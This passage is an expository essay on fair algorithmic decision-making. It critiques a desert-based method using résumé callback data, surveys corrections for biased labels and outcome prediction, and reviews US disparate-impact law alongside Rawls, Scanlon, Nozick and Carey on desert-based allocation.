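For real decisions, Zhang and colleagues used the field experiment in Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). In 2001 and 2002, the two economists answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service jobs. They usually sent each employer four résumés, two of higher and two of lower quality, and put a distinctively Black name on one résumé of each quality. They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates and asked people in Chicago which race each name suggested.

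Résumés with White names got callbacks 9.65% of the time, against 6.45% for those with Black names, a gap about as large as the gain from eight more years of experience. The measure is crude, since a callback isn't a job and many Black Americans don't have distinctively Black names. But the names were assigned to résumés at random, so it is very plausible that race made no difference to what the applicants deserved.

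There is also some support for one-way unfairness. About 8.4% of employers favoured the White applicants and 3.5% favoured the Black applicants, but the smaller figure could be due to chance. In *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2020) modelled each employer as having its own probabilities of calling back White and Black applicants. They estimated that at least 13% of the jobs involved discrimination against Black applicants, and they could explain the callbacks without assuming that any employer favoured Black applicants.

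This makes reverse discrimination unlikely to be a serious problem, but it doesn't deal with ordinary mistakes or a shortage of interview slots. If employers called every White applicant who deserved it, over 90% of the White-named résumés did not deserve a call. Since the names were assigned at random, the same must be true of the Black-named ones. Bertrand and Mullainathan picked the résumés to fit the advertised jobs, and they believed that firms typically received hundreds of applications for each. So "deserving a call" has to mean something like being among the few applicants an unbiased employer would have had time to interview.

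Zhang and colleagues estimate θ at 0.0161, with a 95% interval from 0.0085 to 0.0236, so about 1.6% of the applicants got a decision they did not deserve. This looks like a new finding, but it is the old one divided by two. Among Black applicants, the share who got the wrong decision is the deserved rate minus their callback rate. Among White applicants, it is their callback rate minus the deserved rate. When chance gives half the résumés each kind of name, averaging the two shares cancels the deserved rate:

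θ = ½(τ − μ0) + ½(μ1 − τ) = ½(μ1 − μ0).

Half of the callback gap of 0.0320 is 0.0160, and halving the ends of the gap's confidence interval gives 0.0084 and about 0.0237. The estimate would have been almost the same with any choice of Z, so it can't show whether the method correctly identified who deserved a call, or how much of the gap is discrimination and how much is preferential treatment.

Those further results depend on résumé quality, which Zhang and colleagues use as Z. They argue that quality can't have affected the bias directly because employers never saw the label "high" or "low". But employers did see the features the label stood for. Bertrand and Mullainathan put an email address on 92% of the higher-quality résumés and 3% of the lower-quality ones. Zhang and colleagues control for twelve characteristics, including experience, honours and volunteering, but not for having an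 email address. With those controls in place, the label may largely indicate whether a résumé had an email address. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's analysis, an email address raised callbacks by about three percentage points for White names and made no difference for Black names. One would expect this kind of pattern if Z did affect the bias.

The callback rates by quality raise the same doubt. Better résumés raised the rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for White names but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black names. These figures pass all three checks on the assumptions, but the formula then gives deserved rates of about 0.23 and 0.25 and a β of −0.19, and a probability can't be negative. The formula is meant for applicants with the same X, and the small rise for Black names is statistically compatible with both no rise and the 1.5 points or so that the model would predict if β were zero, so the negative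 result doesn't refute the model. It does suggest that the data contain little information about β. Zhang and colleagues find β close to zero for almost everyone and conclude that the unfairness was mainly discrimination against Black applicants. Their curves can't go below zero, so an estimate near zero could also mean that a negative value would have fit the data better.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that α is near zero for most applicants but about 0.6 for a cluster of 100 to 200, nearly all of whom applied to be sales representatives. They suggest that jobs with a lot of customer contact leave more room for discrimination. Uneven discrimination is plausible, since Kline and Walters also found that employers discriminate very little in most jobs and heavily in a few. The link with sales has less support, because Bertrand and Mullainathan found no significant difference in the racial gap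 between occupations (p = 0.922), nor a larger gap in jobs that required communication skills. Employers called back 8.15% of White-named and 5.16% of Black-named applicants for sales representative posts. If β is zero, these rates imply an average α of 0.37, which is only slightly above the 0.33 for the whole experiment and below the 0.47 for administrative supervisors. Sales representatives made up 15% of the advertisements, so the estimate for them rests on perhaps 50 callbacks. The cluster may reflect real discrimination, but it needs to be confirmed in other data.

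Zhang and colleagues also compared which résumés each model would select for a callback if its overall callback rate had to stay at about 8%. The models mostly rejected the same résumés, but their decisions differed much more on the Black-named résumés that the desert method would select. The ordinary model would reject 65% of these, the fairness constraint and Jiang and Nachum's method would each reject 51%, and the model that ignores names would reject 34%.

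Nobody knows which of these applicants deserved a call, so the disagreement does not show that the other models are wrong. If β is zero, the name-blind model estimates τ(1 − α/2), the average of the callback rates for the two kinds of name. If α were also the same for everyone, the model would rank applicants in the same order as the desert method. So apart from estimation error, the 34% comes from differences in α between applicants, such as the cluster in sales. These differences are the least supported part of the analysis.

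### Other corrections for biased labels

The idea that recorded decisions are corrupted versions of better ones is older than the desert decision. Jiang and Nachum suppose that past decision-makers meant to be accurate but were biased. Their central assumption is that the biased decisions are as close as possible to the true ones for the amount of bias they contain. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It follows that

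P(true label y | x) ∝ P(biased label y | x) × exp(Σ λk ck(x, y)),

where each ck expresses a fairness condition that the true labels satisfy and each λk measures how strongly the records violate it.

The correction only changes how much each record counts in training. The algorithm trains a model, checks whether it selects one group too rarely, gives more weight to that group's past acceptances and less to its rejections, and trains again. If acceptances count twice as much as rejections, the group's odds of acceptance double, so a probability of 20% becomes 33%.

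Jiang and Nachum tested this on images of handwritten digits after changing a random 20% of the training labels to "2". A model trained on the corrupted labels got 88.18% of new digits right, their method got 96.16%, and a model trained on the true labels got 97.85%. They knew the true labels for the digits, as Zhang and colleagues did in their simulations, but on data about income, lending and crime, they could only measure errors against the recorded labels.

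Jiang and Nachum's method has the considerable advantage of not needing an auxiliary variable, since good ones are hard to find. But its simplest version assumes that favourable true labels are equally common in both groups. Zhang and colleagues assume this only for people with the same qualifications. They also object that Jiang and Nachum's closeness assumption is harder to interpret causally and may not be enough to determine the true labels.

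An ordinary fairness constraint can sometimes recover the desert decision from biased records too. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves this for equal opportunity, which requires the model to select the same share of people with a recorded "yes" in each group. The proof covers data in which some deserving members of one group are wrongly recorded as a "no". If these errors are not too common and the other group is large enough, the most accurate model of the biased labels that satisfies equal opportunity is also the best model of the true labels. This is an exception to the argument that constraints leave a model aimed at the wrong target, though the proof does not extend to equalised odds or statistical parity under conditions this broad.

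More recent work uses information from outside the records. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) describes the bias in a short logical program, for example that a lender wrongly refuses some proportion of a group. Users set the proportion from their knowledge of the field, or estimate it from a small set of cases with both a biased and an unbiased label. A firm with such a set would not need Z, but someone would have to produce the unbiased labels.

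Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, object that reweighting and similar corrections rest on strong assumptions about how the bias arose, and instead change what the model learns from. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme, treated the admissions officers' scores as the truth, and added points to men's scores and subtracted them from women's. A model trained on numerical summaries of the application documents reproduced the bias, and when the added bias was largest, its top fifth of applicants included almost no women. Removing names, pronouns and other signs of gender was not enough, because a model could still predict applicants' gender from the edited documents with an AUC of 0.812.

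Islev and colleagues then worked with admissions staff to list 396 relevant measures, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendations, and had a language model score every application on them. A model restricted to these measures showed almost no gender bias and chose the applicants with the highest true scores. The biased scores can still affect how much weight each measure gets. If women do more public service and past officers marked women down, the model may learn to undervalue public service.

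## The case for predicting outcomes and settling justice separately

Corrections for biased labels start from flawed decisions and try to infer better ones. A bank can avoid much of that work by predicting whether applicants will repay instead. People who favour this approach think a model should forecast something observable as accurately as possible, and that justice should be addressed in the rule that turns forecasts into decisions. They may care about desert as much as Zhang and colleagues do, but they would account for it in that rule.

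### Prediction and decision

Kuppler and colleagues (2022), in *From fair predictions to just decisions*, set out the division between prediction and justice in detail. They consider an institution with a fixed number of units of some good, such as loans or kidney transplants, and more candidates than units. It needs an allocation principle, a rule for choosing recipients by some criterion Y. It needs a model to predict Y only if it doesn't yet know Y for every candidate.

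Kuppler and colleagues call predictions fair or unfair and allocation principles just or unjust. Suppose a bank lends to the applicants most likely to repay, and this rule is just, since a good chance of repaying is a sign that someone deserves a loan. If the bank's model underestimates women's chances of repaying, the bank applies a just rule to unfair predictions.

The same forecast can serve opposite selection rules. In one of their examples, a university department predicts researchers' future h-index, a measure of how much other researchers cite their work. To interview the most deserving candidates, the department can invite those with the highest predictions, and to give a career-support programme to the staff who need it most, it can pick those with the lowest.

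Some rules need a different forecast, or none at all.

| Principle | What the institution has to know | Who receives the good |
|---|---|---|
| Equality of treatment | Nothing about the candidates | Winners of a lottery |
| Desert | Contribution, effort or sacrifice | Those with the most |
| Need | How far each candidate is from an acceptable state | Those furthest away |
| Efficiency | How much the good would improve each candidate's result | Those who would gain most |

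To run the support programme efficiently, the department would have to predict how much the programme would raise each person's h-index, and a model that predicts only the h-index can't do that. So the department can't build its model first and discuss justice later. Kuppler and colleagues accept this, and want designers to first choose a principle of justice they can defend to everyone affected, then pick a criterion that fits it, then predict the criterion, and finally look for bias at each stage.

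### Approximate justice

If questions of justice are settled in the decision rule, it is less clear what statistical fairness constraints are for. They compare groups, whereas most theories of justice describe what each individual should receive. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) explains that no real system gives everyone exactly what a theory requires, and the people who get less than they should may be concentrated in one group. On this account, fairness criteria test whether they are.

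Suppose justice requires a clinic to treat 200 urgent cases, 100 from each of two districts, and the clinic misses 20 of them. If it misses ten from each district, its mistakes don't favour either one. If it misses 19 from one and one from the other, the uneven split is also what Hertweck and colleagues call a structural injustice. A clinic that missed 60 from each district would pass a test that compares the districts, but it would be much further from justice than in either of the first two cases. Hertweck and colleagues therefore recommend checking both how close the system comes to the ideal for individuals and how its deviations are distributed across groups. They also warn practitioners not to treat meeting a fairness criterion as proof of justice.

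This account fits a desert-based system too, but only if someone knows what each person deserved, which a firm's callbacks don't show.

Kuppler and colleagues apply fairness to prediction errors instead, and they object to checking only the groups that discrimination law protects. If a public employment office uses a model that underrates left-handed people, left-handed jobseekers can't take their business elsewhere. Their proposed condition, error fairness, is

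ε ⟂ (V, U),

where ε is the prediction error, V is everything the model can observe about a candidate, and U is everything relevant that it can't. Taken literally, this is out of reach. Borrowers who fall ill after taking out a loan will default more often than the model predicted, so the errors depend on an unobserved feature unless the model can foresee illness. Kuppler and colleagues treat the condition as an aspiration. In practice they would test how much of the variation in the errors the observed features can explain, which should be close to none.

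### Why predict something observable

The strongest reason is that people can check predictions against what happens. If a bank gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 90% chance of repaying and only 750 repay, its model is wrong, and people with very different views about justice can agree on that. They have no similar way to check a claim that 90% of 1,000 applicants deserved a loan. Zhang and colleagues could check their estimates of desert only in simulations.

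Outsiders can also audit errors of this kind. If the bank's model gives a group of women a 90% chance of repaying and 96% of them repay, its predictions for them are too low, and a regulator can demand a correction without first deciding what any of them deserved.

The other main reason is that the moral choices stay visible. A bank's board can read a rule such as "lend to anyone above 85%, or above 80% for a first loan" and argue about it. When a model predicts desert, some of these choices become part of its assumptions, such as which qualifications count as relevant. This advantage is a matter of degree, because Zhang and colleagues state their moral adjustment openly, as κ, and choosing an outcome to predict is also a moral choice, which builders can easily mistake for a technical one. Leaving the rule to people also doesn't guarantee that the right people choose it. Kuppler and colleagues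 expect institutions, politicians, candidates and the public to bargain over it, and the side with more bargaining power has a better chance of getting the rule it wants.

### Looking for quality instead of copying recruiters

Developers often train AI systems to copy past decisions because the data are easy to get, though almost nobody defends this as an ideal. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, describe two ways of doing it. Some developers train a model to predict whom recruiters interviewed. Others train it to predict whom the firm hired, but count everyone who never got an interview as a failure. Li and colleagues reject both because each method conflates a recruiter's decision with the quality of that decision.

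Li and colleagues studied 88,666 applications, from 2016 to 2019, for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants on their résumés alone, and only a tenth of the interviews led to a hire. The researchers trained a model on the interviewed applicants to predict who would be hired if interviewed, and compared it with a model that imitated the recruiters. Each model picked its top quarter of a later set of interviewees. The company had hired 18% of the people whom only the hiring model picked, and 7% of those whom only the imitation model picked.

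They also built a version that explores, meaning that it favours applicants about whom the firm has more to learn. Its score is

predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × B(X),

where the bonus B(X) is larger for applicants whose features X are unusual in the training data. Suppose two applicants each have a predicted chance of 20%, but one has a typical background and a bonus of 0.02, while the other has a theatre degree and a bonus of 0.08. Their scores are about 0.24 and 0.36, so the theatre graduate gets the interview. Her result then goes into the training data, and the bonus for people like her shrinks.

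| Who chooses the interviewees | Share the company would hire | Share who are Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Ordinary hiring model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% |

The two models began with identical predictions and differed only in how they used them, so at first the decision rule alone determined which model gave more interviews to Black and Hispanic applicants. This is good evidence that the rule should be examined separately from the predictions, and it counts against always choosing the applicants with the highest predictions. A desertist might be uneasy about both models, since the theatre graduate gets her interview partly because the company knows little about people like her.

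When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model, the Black and Hispanic share fell from 24% to 14%. When they made the ordinary model match the racial mix of the applicant pool, the share whom the company would hire fell to about 10%, no better than the recruiters.

But the outcome in this study is less objective than loan repayment. "Hired" means that the company's interviewers voted for an applicant, partly on cultural fit, and the applicant accepted. Li and colleagues acknowledge that managers' biases may affect this, and they claim only to improve the company's decisions by its own standards. They could not use performance ratings as the target instead, because fewer than 300 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had one. Among the 180 workers they could analyse, those whom the imitation model favoured were less likely to get a top rating,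 so there is no sign that recruiters were accepting fewer hires to find better workers.

### Outcomes exist only for the people chosen

The hiring shares for the two models are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the models selected. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A bank likewise never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Zhang and colleagues' method has a real advantage here, because it can learn from observed decisions, which exist for every applicant.

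Li and colleagues illustrate the danger with theatre graduates. Suppose 50 apply and recruiters interview five, chosen for some strength that the data don't record. If the company hires two of the five, a model will estimate that theatre graduates have a 40% chance of being hired if interviewed, although the other 45 may be much weaker. If recruiters interview none, the model has no direct evidence about theatre graduates.

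To estimate the missing results, Li and colleagues gave more weight to interviewed applicants who had been unlikely to get an interview. Someone with a 5% chance of an interview, for example, stands in for 20 similar applicants. This works only if the data include all the relevant information that recruiters acted on. That is fairly plausible here, because recruiters never met the applicants and saw little beyond the standardised fields the researchers had.

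The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot hidden quality, the company should have hired a larger share of the people who got past the strict ones, but it didn't. Li and colleagues then looked at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter. The company hired about 8.5% of those with high scores from the exploring model and 6.3% of those with low scores. The standard errors are 2.6 and 1.2 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance. The evidence for the models comes mostly from the reweighted estimates and the comparison among interviewees.

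Exploration tackles the problem more directly by collecting outcomes for the kinds of people recruiters used to reject. The study could only imitate this with old records, so the exploring model learned from choosing an applicant only when a recruiter had chosen them too.

### When the forecast is accurate and the target is wrong

The health programme that predicted cost instead of need is a harder test for this view. In a 2019 study, Obermeyer and colleagues examined the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. An algorithm gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically considered the top 3% for a programme of extra care and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile.

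The researchers compared the scores with the patients' health. At the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Yet Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Black patients cost roughly $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of the top group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

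They then trained new models on the hospital's data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the original problem in a national dataset of 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

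Kuppler and colleagues use the term "operationalisation bias" for the error that comes from a poor proxy. They distinguish it from measurement bias, where the indicator may be reasonable but the records distort it. For example, a parole board that uses arrests to count past offences will overstate Black people's offending if the police arrest them more readily for the same conduct.

The hospital case gives some support to people who favour predicting outcomes. The researchers found the algorithm's bias by comparing one set of records with another, and the remedy was a better observable target. But an audit of the cost predictions alone would have missed the bias. The researchers found it because they asked whether cost was the right thing to predict, and because the hospital happened to have good data on illness.

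### The better worker who produces less

A better measure of output would not help Daryl, the skilled applicant who would be slowed down by racist colleagues at the widget factory. Suppose he would make 60 widgets an hour among decent colleagues but 35 in this factory, where John would make 45. An accurate outcome model would predict the lower figure for Daryl and so favor John. Widgets are what the factory wants, whereas the hospital used cost as a careless stand-in for something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Daryl's merit as internal to him and his output only as evidence of it. Similarly, a Nobel Prize is good evidence that someone is a great physicist, but it could go to someone who stole the research.

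On the two-step view, the decision rule should correct this. But a rule that receives only the numbers 35 and 45 can't distinguish a skilled worker whom colleagues obstruct from a mediocre one. Adding points for race would help every applicant of Daryl's race, including those whom nobody would obstruct. The factory could instead predict what each applicant would produce among decent colleagues, which is much closer to what a desertist wants. But nobody at this factory has observed that output, so the prediction lacks the main advantage of outcomes, which is that people can check them.

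A better reply is that the forecast holds only if the factory stays as it is. Managers could hire Daryl and stop the obstruction, and they might even use the forecast to estimate how much output they would lose to the racism. To do that, they would need to know why his predicted output is low as well as how low it is.

Daryl's case is an example of what the philosopher Alan Wertheimer called "reaction qualifications", features that help someone do a job because of how other people respond to them. Customers buy more from a personable saleswoman, and racist customers buy more from one of their own race. A sales forecast includes both effects, though most people would call only the first a merit. Beauty in a saleswoman is harder to classify, and so is being a woman in gynaecology, where many patients prefer a female doctor. Ronald Dworkin once wrote that black skin would count as merit where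 it helped a doctor do a particular job better, but he later withdrew the claim. Someone has to decide which of these reactions count as merits before a firm can use sales or output as its target, because sales records don't separate them.

### What employment law requires

American employers aren't completely free to choose a target. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an applicant can prove discrimination by showing either disparate treatment, which is intentional, or disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking criterion unintentionally screens out one group more than another (UNC School of Government, *Anti-Discrimination Law Under the Second Trump Administration*, 2025).

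According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the applicant in an impact case has to show that a particular selection procedure causes the disparity. The employer then has to prove that the procedure is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. None of this requires a court to decide who deserved the job. But the job-relatedness requirement does rule out some targets, however accurately a model predicts them. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) says the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. She used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII. If the widget factory's forecasts screened out most applicants of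 Daryl's race, he could presumably argue that a skills test would be a less discriminatory way to find good workers.

The federal government has been trying to narrow this kind of liability. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy". *Trump's Executive Order*, a critical account by The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, says the order aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and tells agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department declared the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional, on the ground that they pressured employers to discriminate by race. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reports that the department's opinion treats aptitude tests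 and background checks as presumptively job-related. An employer would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The factory's output forecast would probably meet that standard.

Both sides of this dispute can appeal to merit. A desertist would object to an employer that hires by race to avoid a lawsuit, which is the danger the order and the opinion mainly address. A desertist would also object to an employer that rejects good applicants with a test unrelated to the job, and Burrows defends impact liability as a protection against that.

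The statute has not changed. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law, so employers can still lose disparate impact cases. The EEOC plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which since 1978 have set out how employers can show that a test is job-related. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October 2026 that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026) reports that the commission voted that same month to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories.

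If the guidelines were rescinded, employers would still have to prove job-relatedness but would lose the standard method of doing so. Private applicants and state agencies could still sue, and some states and cities require bias audits of automated hiring tools. Ogletree Deakins therefore advises employers to keep the records that connect their selection procedures to the job.

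## The case against allocating by desert

American discrimination law lets an employer defend a test without showing that the people who pass deserve the job. Several philosophers think an allocation can likewise be just without being based on desert. Some reject desert as a basis for distributing income and jobs across a society, while others object only to using it for goods such as housing or medical care. If they are right, a model that perfectly predicted which decisions people deserve could still be designed for the wrong goal.

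### Just institutions first

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, asks what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own talents or social position. He thinks they would choose equal basic liberties, and would allow inequalities only if these benefit the least advantaged and everyone has a fair chance at the better positions. Once a society has such rules, people gain claims by doing what the rules encourage. For example, if a public hospital promises higher pay to nurses who retrain, those who do so have a right to it. Rawls calls these claims legitimate expectations. A just society meets them, but its rules don't have to match what people deserved before the rules existed.

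Rawls rejects the widespread view that justice is centrally about giving people what they morally deserve. *Legitimate expectations* (2015), an entry in a reference work on Rawls, counts this among the most radical features of his theory. Rawls says that organising a society to reward moral desert would be like having property "in order to punish thieves". Theft can't exist without property, so punishing it can't be the purpose of property. Similarly, he defines moral worth as having a sense of justice, which means wanting to follow just rules, so we can't use moral worth to work out what those rules should be.

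Rawls also argues that pay in a fair market would not track desert. What a worker contributes depends on how many others have the same skill and how much customers want the product. If a singer's style goes out of fashion, her contribution falls, but she is no less deserving. Rawls still expects firms to pay for effort and training, since they have to attract people to hard jobs and long courses, but how much they pay depends on the rest of society. If everyone can get training, more people qualify and the premium for it shrinks. Scheffler (2003), in *Distributive Justice and Economic Desert*, also holds that a theory can reject distribution by desert and still give weight to effort and contribution. So a Rawlsian might build a hiring model that uses the same qualifications as one built to reward desert, but for different reasons.

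Defenders of desert object that institutions can be unjust, so we need some standard outside them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desert gives the example of slavery, whose rules might require strong, healthy people to work unpaid in the fields. Nobody thinks that these people therefore deserve to. The example refutes the view that existing rules determine what people deserve, but Rawls doesn't hold it, and he can condemn slavery on his own principles without mentioning desert. The objection is a bigger problem for a firm that wants to use his theory today, because Rawls says that rules settle people's claims when the surrounding economic arrangements are just, and few people would say that any existing society's arrangements are.

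A second objection is that Rawls attacks a kind of desert that most modern desertists don't defend. According to the Stanford entry, he seems to have in mind a government that matches people's happiness to their virtue. Miller and Mulligan want employers to look at contribution or merit instead. Rawls accepts that a team that lost through bad luck may have deserved to win, if it showed more of the skills the game calls for. He calls this a nonmoral sense of desert, and it is close to the sense in which Nadia, the rejected bookkeeper, deserved an interview. Rawls is right that prizes would not go to the virtuous even if the better team always won, but a firm choosing a bookkeeper isn't trying to reward virtue.

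According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on meritocracy, Margaret Holmgren and James Sterba argue that people choosing rules in the way Rawls describes would pick a system based on desert.

### Scanlon on economic desert

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon accepts much of what defenders of desert say, including that desert differs from entitlement and that good consequences don't make a treatment deserved. Following Feinberg, he holds that a deserved treatment must be a standard way of expressing a deserved attitude, such as gratitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he examines four reasons why some citizens might deserve more money than others: moral merit, effort, contribution and talent. He argues that each one either isn't a basis for desert or can't explain why these people should get more, and that plausible claims to higher pay are claims of justice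 that don't depend on desert.

His conditions are harder to meet than they look. This is easiest to see with moral merit. Someone who nurses a dying neighbour deserves gratitude, but a higher salary at her insurance firm would be a strange way to express it.

A man who cleans sewers all night has a good claim to extra pay, which makes effort seem a more promising basis for desert. But he could easily be owed that pay as compensation for an unpleasant job, and his claim would be just as strong if nobody admired him for doing it.

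If people deserve rewards for what they contribute, it is still hard to say how much they deserve. A chemist who invents a useful drug deserves thanks, but her income from it depends heavily on patent law. If she says that she deserves whatever the law lets her charge, or that high rewards encourage other chemists, she is appealing to entitlement or to consequences rather than to desert.

Claims of desert based on talent have a similar problem. A gifted violinist deserves admiration, which audiences can express by applauding. The claim that she should also be rich needs a further reason, such as that people freely chose to buy tickets.

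Scanlon suggests that people can deserve the unequal benefits that a just institution's rules give them, but that something other than desert has to justify the institution. The Stanford entry offers a reply on behalf of desertists like Feldman: citizens may deserve to live under a just scheme because they need one to flourish and no individual could set one up alone. Desert would then justify the institution too. But this reply bases desert on need, so, like Feldman's own theory, it uses a much broader notion of desert than Zhang and colleagues do.

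The argument also seems weaker for jobs than for money. Giving someone a job is a fairly standard way of recognising ability, much like giving a prize. A defender of desert could accept everything Scanlon says about salaries and still hold that the best candidate deserves to be appointed.

### Fair exchange without a pattern

Robert Nozick denies that a just distribution has to fit any pattern, whether of desert, need or equality. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argues that people are entitled to whatever they acquired fairly, or were freely sold or given by someone entitled to it. He imagines a society that starts with whatever distribution the reader thinks is just, where a million basketball fans each choose to pay 25 cents to see Wilt Chamberlain play. Chamberlain is now $250,000 richer and the original pattern is gone, though nobody did anything wrong. To preserve it, the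 state would have to keep interfering with what people do with their money. *How to Deserve* (2008) describes this as a long-standing worry among classical liberals, that treating justice as desert licenses interference with liberty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on a libertarian view of this kind, owners may hire whomever they like, including friends, relatives or people of a preferred race, provided that both sides agree freely and nobody commits fraud. On this view, the shipping company that rejected Nadia because of her surname did her no injustice. Most people would probably count this against the theory. The theory also supports existing firms less than it first appears to, because it requires the whole history of their property to be fair, and much wealth has theft or slavery in its past.

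Another objection, from Friedrich Hayek, is that rewarding merit can be wasteful. If one programmer writes a program in an afternoon and another struggles for a month to write an equally good one, the second may show more merit, but society gains nothing from the struggle. Hayek wanted people to be as useful as possible "at a minimum of pain and sacrifice", and so with a minimum of merit. He also feared the power of officials who would monitor the market and enforce rewards for merit. David Schmidtz and Peter Boettke reply that this is an objection to central planning, and that markets may recognise merit better than planners do. One firm's hiring model is hardly central planning, but a company whose model scored applicants for most employers in an industry would come much closer to it.

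### Housing, organs and hospital beds

The theories of Rawls and Nozick apply to whole societies, while the political theorist Jon Elster studied how particular institutions share out scarce goods, a subject he called local justice. In *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, Das (2022) draws three common rules from this work. An institution can give the good to those who will be worst off without it, to those who will be best off with it, or to those who will gain the most from it.

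Suppose a hospital has one intensive-care bed and three patients, and can put their chances of survival into numbers.

| Patient | Without the bed | With the bed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Ben | 30% | 75% | 45 points |
| Cara | 60% | 90% | 30 points |

Ana gets the bed if the hospital allocates it by need, Cara if by best outcome, and Ben if by greatest gain. The last rule is hard to check because the hospital can only see how a patient does with the bed or without it, not both.

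Real institutions use all three rules. Homelessness services in most of the United States allocate help mainly by need, often using a vulnerability score. Some elite public schools choose pupils who are already gifted and will end up furthest ahead, even if the school adds little. Battlefield medics treat the soldiers they can help most. Hospitals often give organs to the sickest patients, though transplanting healthier patients earlier might produce better results overall. Das attributes this partly to the harm people would feel if society seemed willing to abandon them.

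None of these rules depends on what anyone deserves. In a notorious case from the 1960s, a Seattle committee considered something like desert when it decided which patients with kidney failure would receive dialysis. It relied heavily on "social worth", which it judged largely by economic status. A defender of desert could reply that the committee judged desert badly. That is fair, but the next committee could judge badly too. The defender could also reply that patients deserve treatment because they are ill, but then allocating by desert is the same as allocating by need.

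Even when each local rule suits the good it allocates, a person could lose out on a school place, a flat and a job, and end up with very little. Das notes that a series of locally just decisions can cause wider problems for a particular group, which an audit of any single system might miss.

### A lottery among qualified applicants

Carey (2024), in *Justice in Hiring*, argues that employers should often choose at random among applicants who are good enough, even though hiring is usually where allocating by desert seems most appropriate. People have a strong interest in meaningful work, because it lets them develop skills, contribute to society, form social bonds and win recognition. An employer therefore needs a good reason to turn someone down, and it has one if hiring that person would be too costly for the firm or too risky for others. Carey counts applicants as "sufficiently qualified"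 once their interest in having a chance outweighs those costs and risks. This threshold already takes the employer's interests into account, so the employer has no further reason to prefer the more qualified applicants among those who meet it.

The most qualified applicant could object to the lottery on several grounds. Often she isn't the one who worked hardest, so she can't always appeal to effort. She might have legitimate expectations, but the firm can avoid disappointing them by announcing the lottery in advance. Sher argues that hiring on merit respects people as agents, but this doesn't help her much. An employer also respects applicants' agency by recognising that their efforts made them good enough, and a job would help any of them to exercise agency in future. Miller thinks pay should match contribution, but the firm can meet that standard by hiring someone less qualified and paying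 them less.

This last answer still leaves the better applicant with the complaint that Miller described, since she loses the chance to earn more.

Perhaps the best reply to Carey is that a lottery creates no additional jobs. Suppose four applicants are good enough, and they would serve 100, 104, 108 and 120 customers a week equally well. One person gets meaningful work whether the firm picks the best applicant or draws lots. But with a lottery the firm serves 108 customers a week on average instead of 120, so 12 people a week go without service to spread the chances among applicants. The example also casts doubt on the idea that setting a bar already protects the firm's interests, because the firm loses more by hiring the weakest of the four when someone much better has applied.

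Carey can answer that applicants with equal claims should have equal chances, even if the total amount of work stays the same. But this assumes that their claims remain equal when one of them would do more good for other people. Carey accepts that this difference can matter for heart surgeons, exceptional designers and inspiring teachers, but maintains that it rarely matters for mortgage brokers or car salespeople. How often it matters is partly an empirical question. Still, this reply to Carey defends hiring by merit by appealing to its benefits for customers, which a desertist like Mulligan would not do.

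Lotteries do have a practical advantage when evaluators are biased, because an applicant's surname can't affect a random draw. A firm that adopted Carey's proposal would need a model only to predict who is good enough. The model could still exclude people unfairly at that stage, as the shipping company did with Nadia, but prejudice could not affect who was chosen from those who got through.

### What fairness metrics take for granted

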